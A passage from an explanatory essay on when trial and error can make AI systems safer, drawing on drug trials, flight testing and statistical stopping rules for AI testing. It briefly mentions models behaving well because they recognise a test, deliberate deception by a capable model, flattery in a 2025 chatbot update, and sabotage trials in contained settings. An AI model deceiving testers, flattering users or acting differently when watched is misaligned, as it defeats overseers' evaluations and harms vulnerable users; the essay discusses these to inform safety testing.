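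Trials are not independent when one cause affects many of them. Agents that share a message board can influence each other, so running a thousand of them does not provide a thousand separate tests. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well throughout. In the extreme case, a thousand passes would reflect a single decision and be no stronger evidence than one pass, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

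### Trials with rules for stopping

Drug researchers and aircraft developers also learn in stages, but they analyse the hazards first and set limits for the stages in advance. Before people take a new drug, researchers study its toxicity in cells and animals. In one common design for early cancer trials, three patients then receive a low dose. If none has a serious reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. Once two patients at the same dose have had serious reactions, the researchers stop increasing the dose.

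Seeing no reaction in three patients is statistically compatible with a reaction rate of up to 63 per cent. The next step is reasonable only because earlier studies and lower doses have given researchers some idea of what to expect. Kaur recalls that regulators once accepted the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough for their purpose, with plans registered in advance.

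Another useful rule comes from flight testing, where engineers calculate how a new aircraft should behave at each speed and test pilots approach the limits in small steps. If the measurements differ from the calculations, the team stops to find out why, even if nothing has broken. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents behave in a way that nobody had planned and let the test continue. Under the flight-test rule, that behaviour would have been enough reason to stop.

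Leveson describes how aviation operators and regulators use experience after an aircraft enters service to check whether the assumptions engineers made during design still hold. An incident can show which assumption was wrong, so they can fix more than the part that failed.

Li and colleagues offer a similar rule for deciding when to stop testing an AI system. They estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. Statisticians first studied this problem for unseen animal species. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If testers run 1,000 sessions and see 20 types of failure once each, the estimate is 20/1,000, or 2 per cent.

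A developer that checks this figure repeatedly and stops when it looks good may just have stopped at a lucky moment. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that holds throughout testing with a chosen level of confidence. The developer sets a tolerance at the start, perhaps 1 per cent, and can stop as soon as the bound falls below it.

The developer also has to define what counts as a new failure. One definition Li and colleagues suggest is a failure that existing repairs would not have dealt with. This discourages narrow patches, because the next variation of the same fault still counts as new and keeps the bound high.

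However, the method assumes that test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. It also counts failures without regard to their severity, but a 1 per cent chance that might be acceptable for an unfamiliar coding error would be unacceptable for an unfamiliar catastrophe.

### Conditions for safe trial and error

Each step in a cycle of trial, failure and repair has to work before the cycle can make a system safer. This gives six conditions:

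1. Everyone exposed can survive the worst plausible failure at this stage, and the developer can undo the damage. Only prior analysis can establish this, because a trial that revealed the worst case would already have caused it.
2. The failure shows itself while people can still act, to someone who has no reason to ignore it.
3. Somebody has the means and the authority to stop the system in time.
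4. The repair removes the cause. To check this, testers need cases that nobody used in designing the repair.
5. The next model and its uses are similar enough for the lesson to apply. If they are not, the developer returns to an earlier and more restricted stage.
6. The developer has decided in advance what will halt the trial and what will allow wider access.

The last two conditions depend largely on the developer, but the others vary with the kind of failure. The judgements in this table follow from the arguments above and the incidents since 2023.

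| Failure | Visible in time? | Survivable and reversible? | Is iteration enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding mistakes, needless refusals, an irritating tone | Usually, because users complain | Usually | Yes, in ordinary uses |
| Small breaches of instructions by a closely monitored agent | Yes, if monitors follow the whole task | Yes, if the agent has little access | Yes, after an analysis of its access |
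| Emotional dependence and suicidal crises | Often not | Not for someone who dies | No |
| Attacks on outside computer systems | Not reliably | Only in part, since nobody can recall stolen data | Only inside containment that others have tried to break |
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | Perhaps not before an attack | No | No |
| Deliberate deception by a very capable model | Probably not | Perhaps not | No |

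A fault can also move from one row to another. The flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update was a harmless annoyance to most users but dangerous to someone with delusions. A developer therefore has to reconsider whether trial and error is still acceptable each time it expands a model's abilities, access or audience.

Developers can still use experiments to study dangers for which iteration is not enough, if they stage the failure somewhere harmless. OpenAI says it looks for ways to study behaviour it cannot observe in the real world, such as testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments. Simulated users can talk about suicide without putting anyone at risk, and testers can ask a model to sabotage a dummy system. Testers can repeat these trials as often as they like, provided they have analysed the containment first. They then have to show that the model behaves the same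 way with real users and systems.
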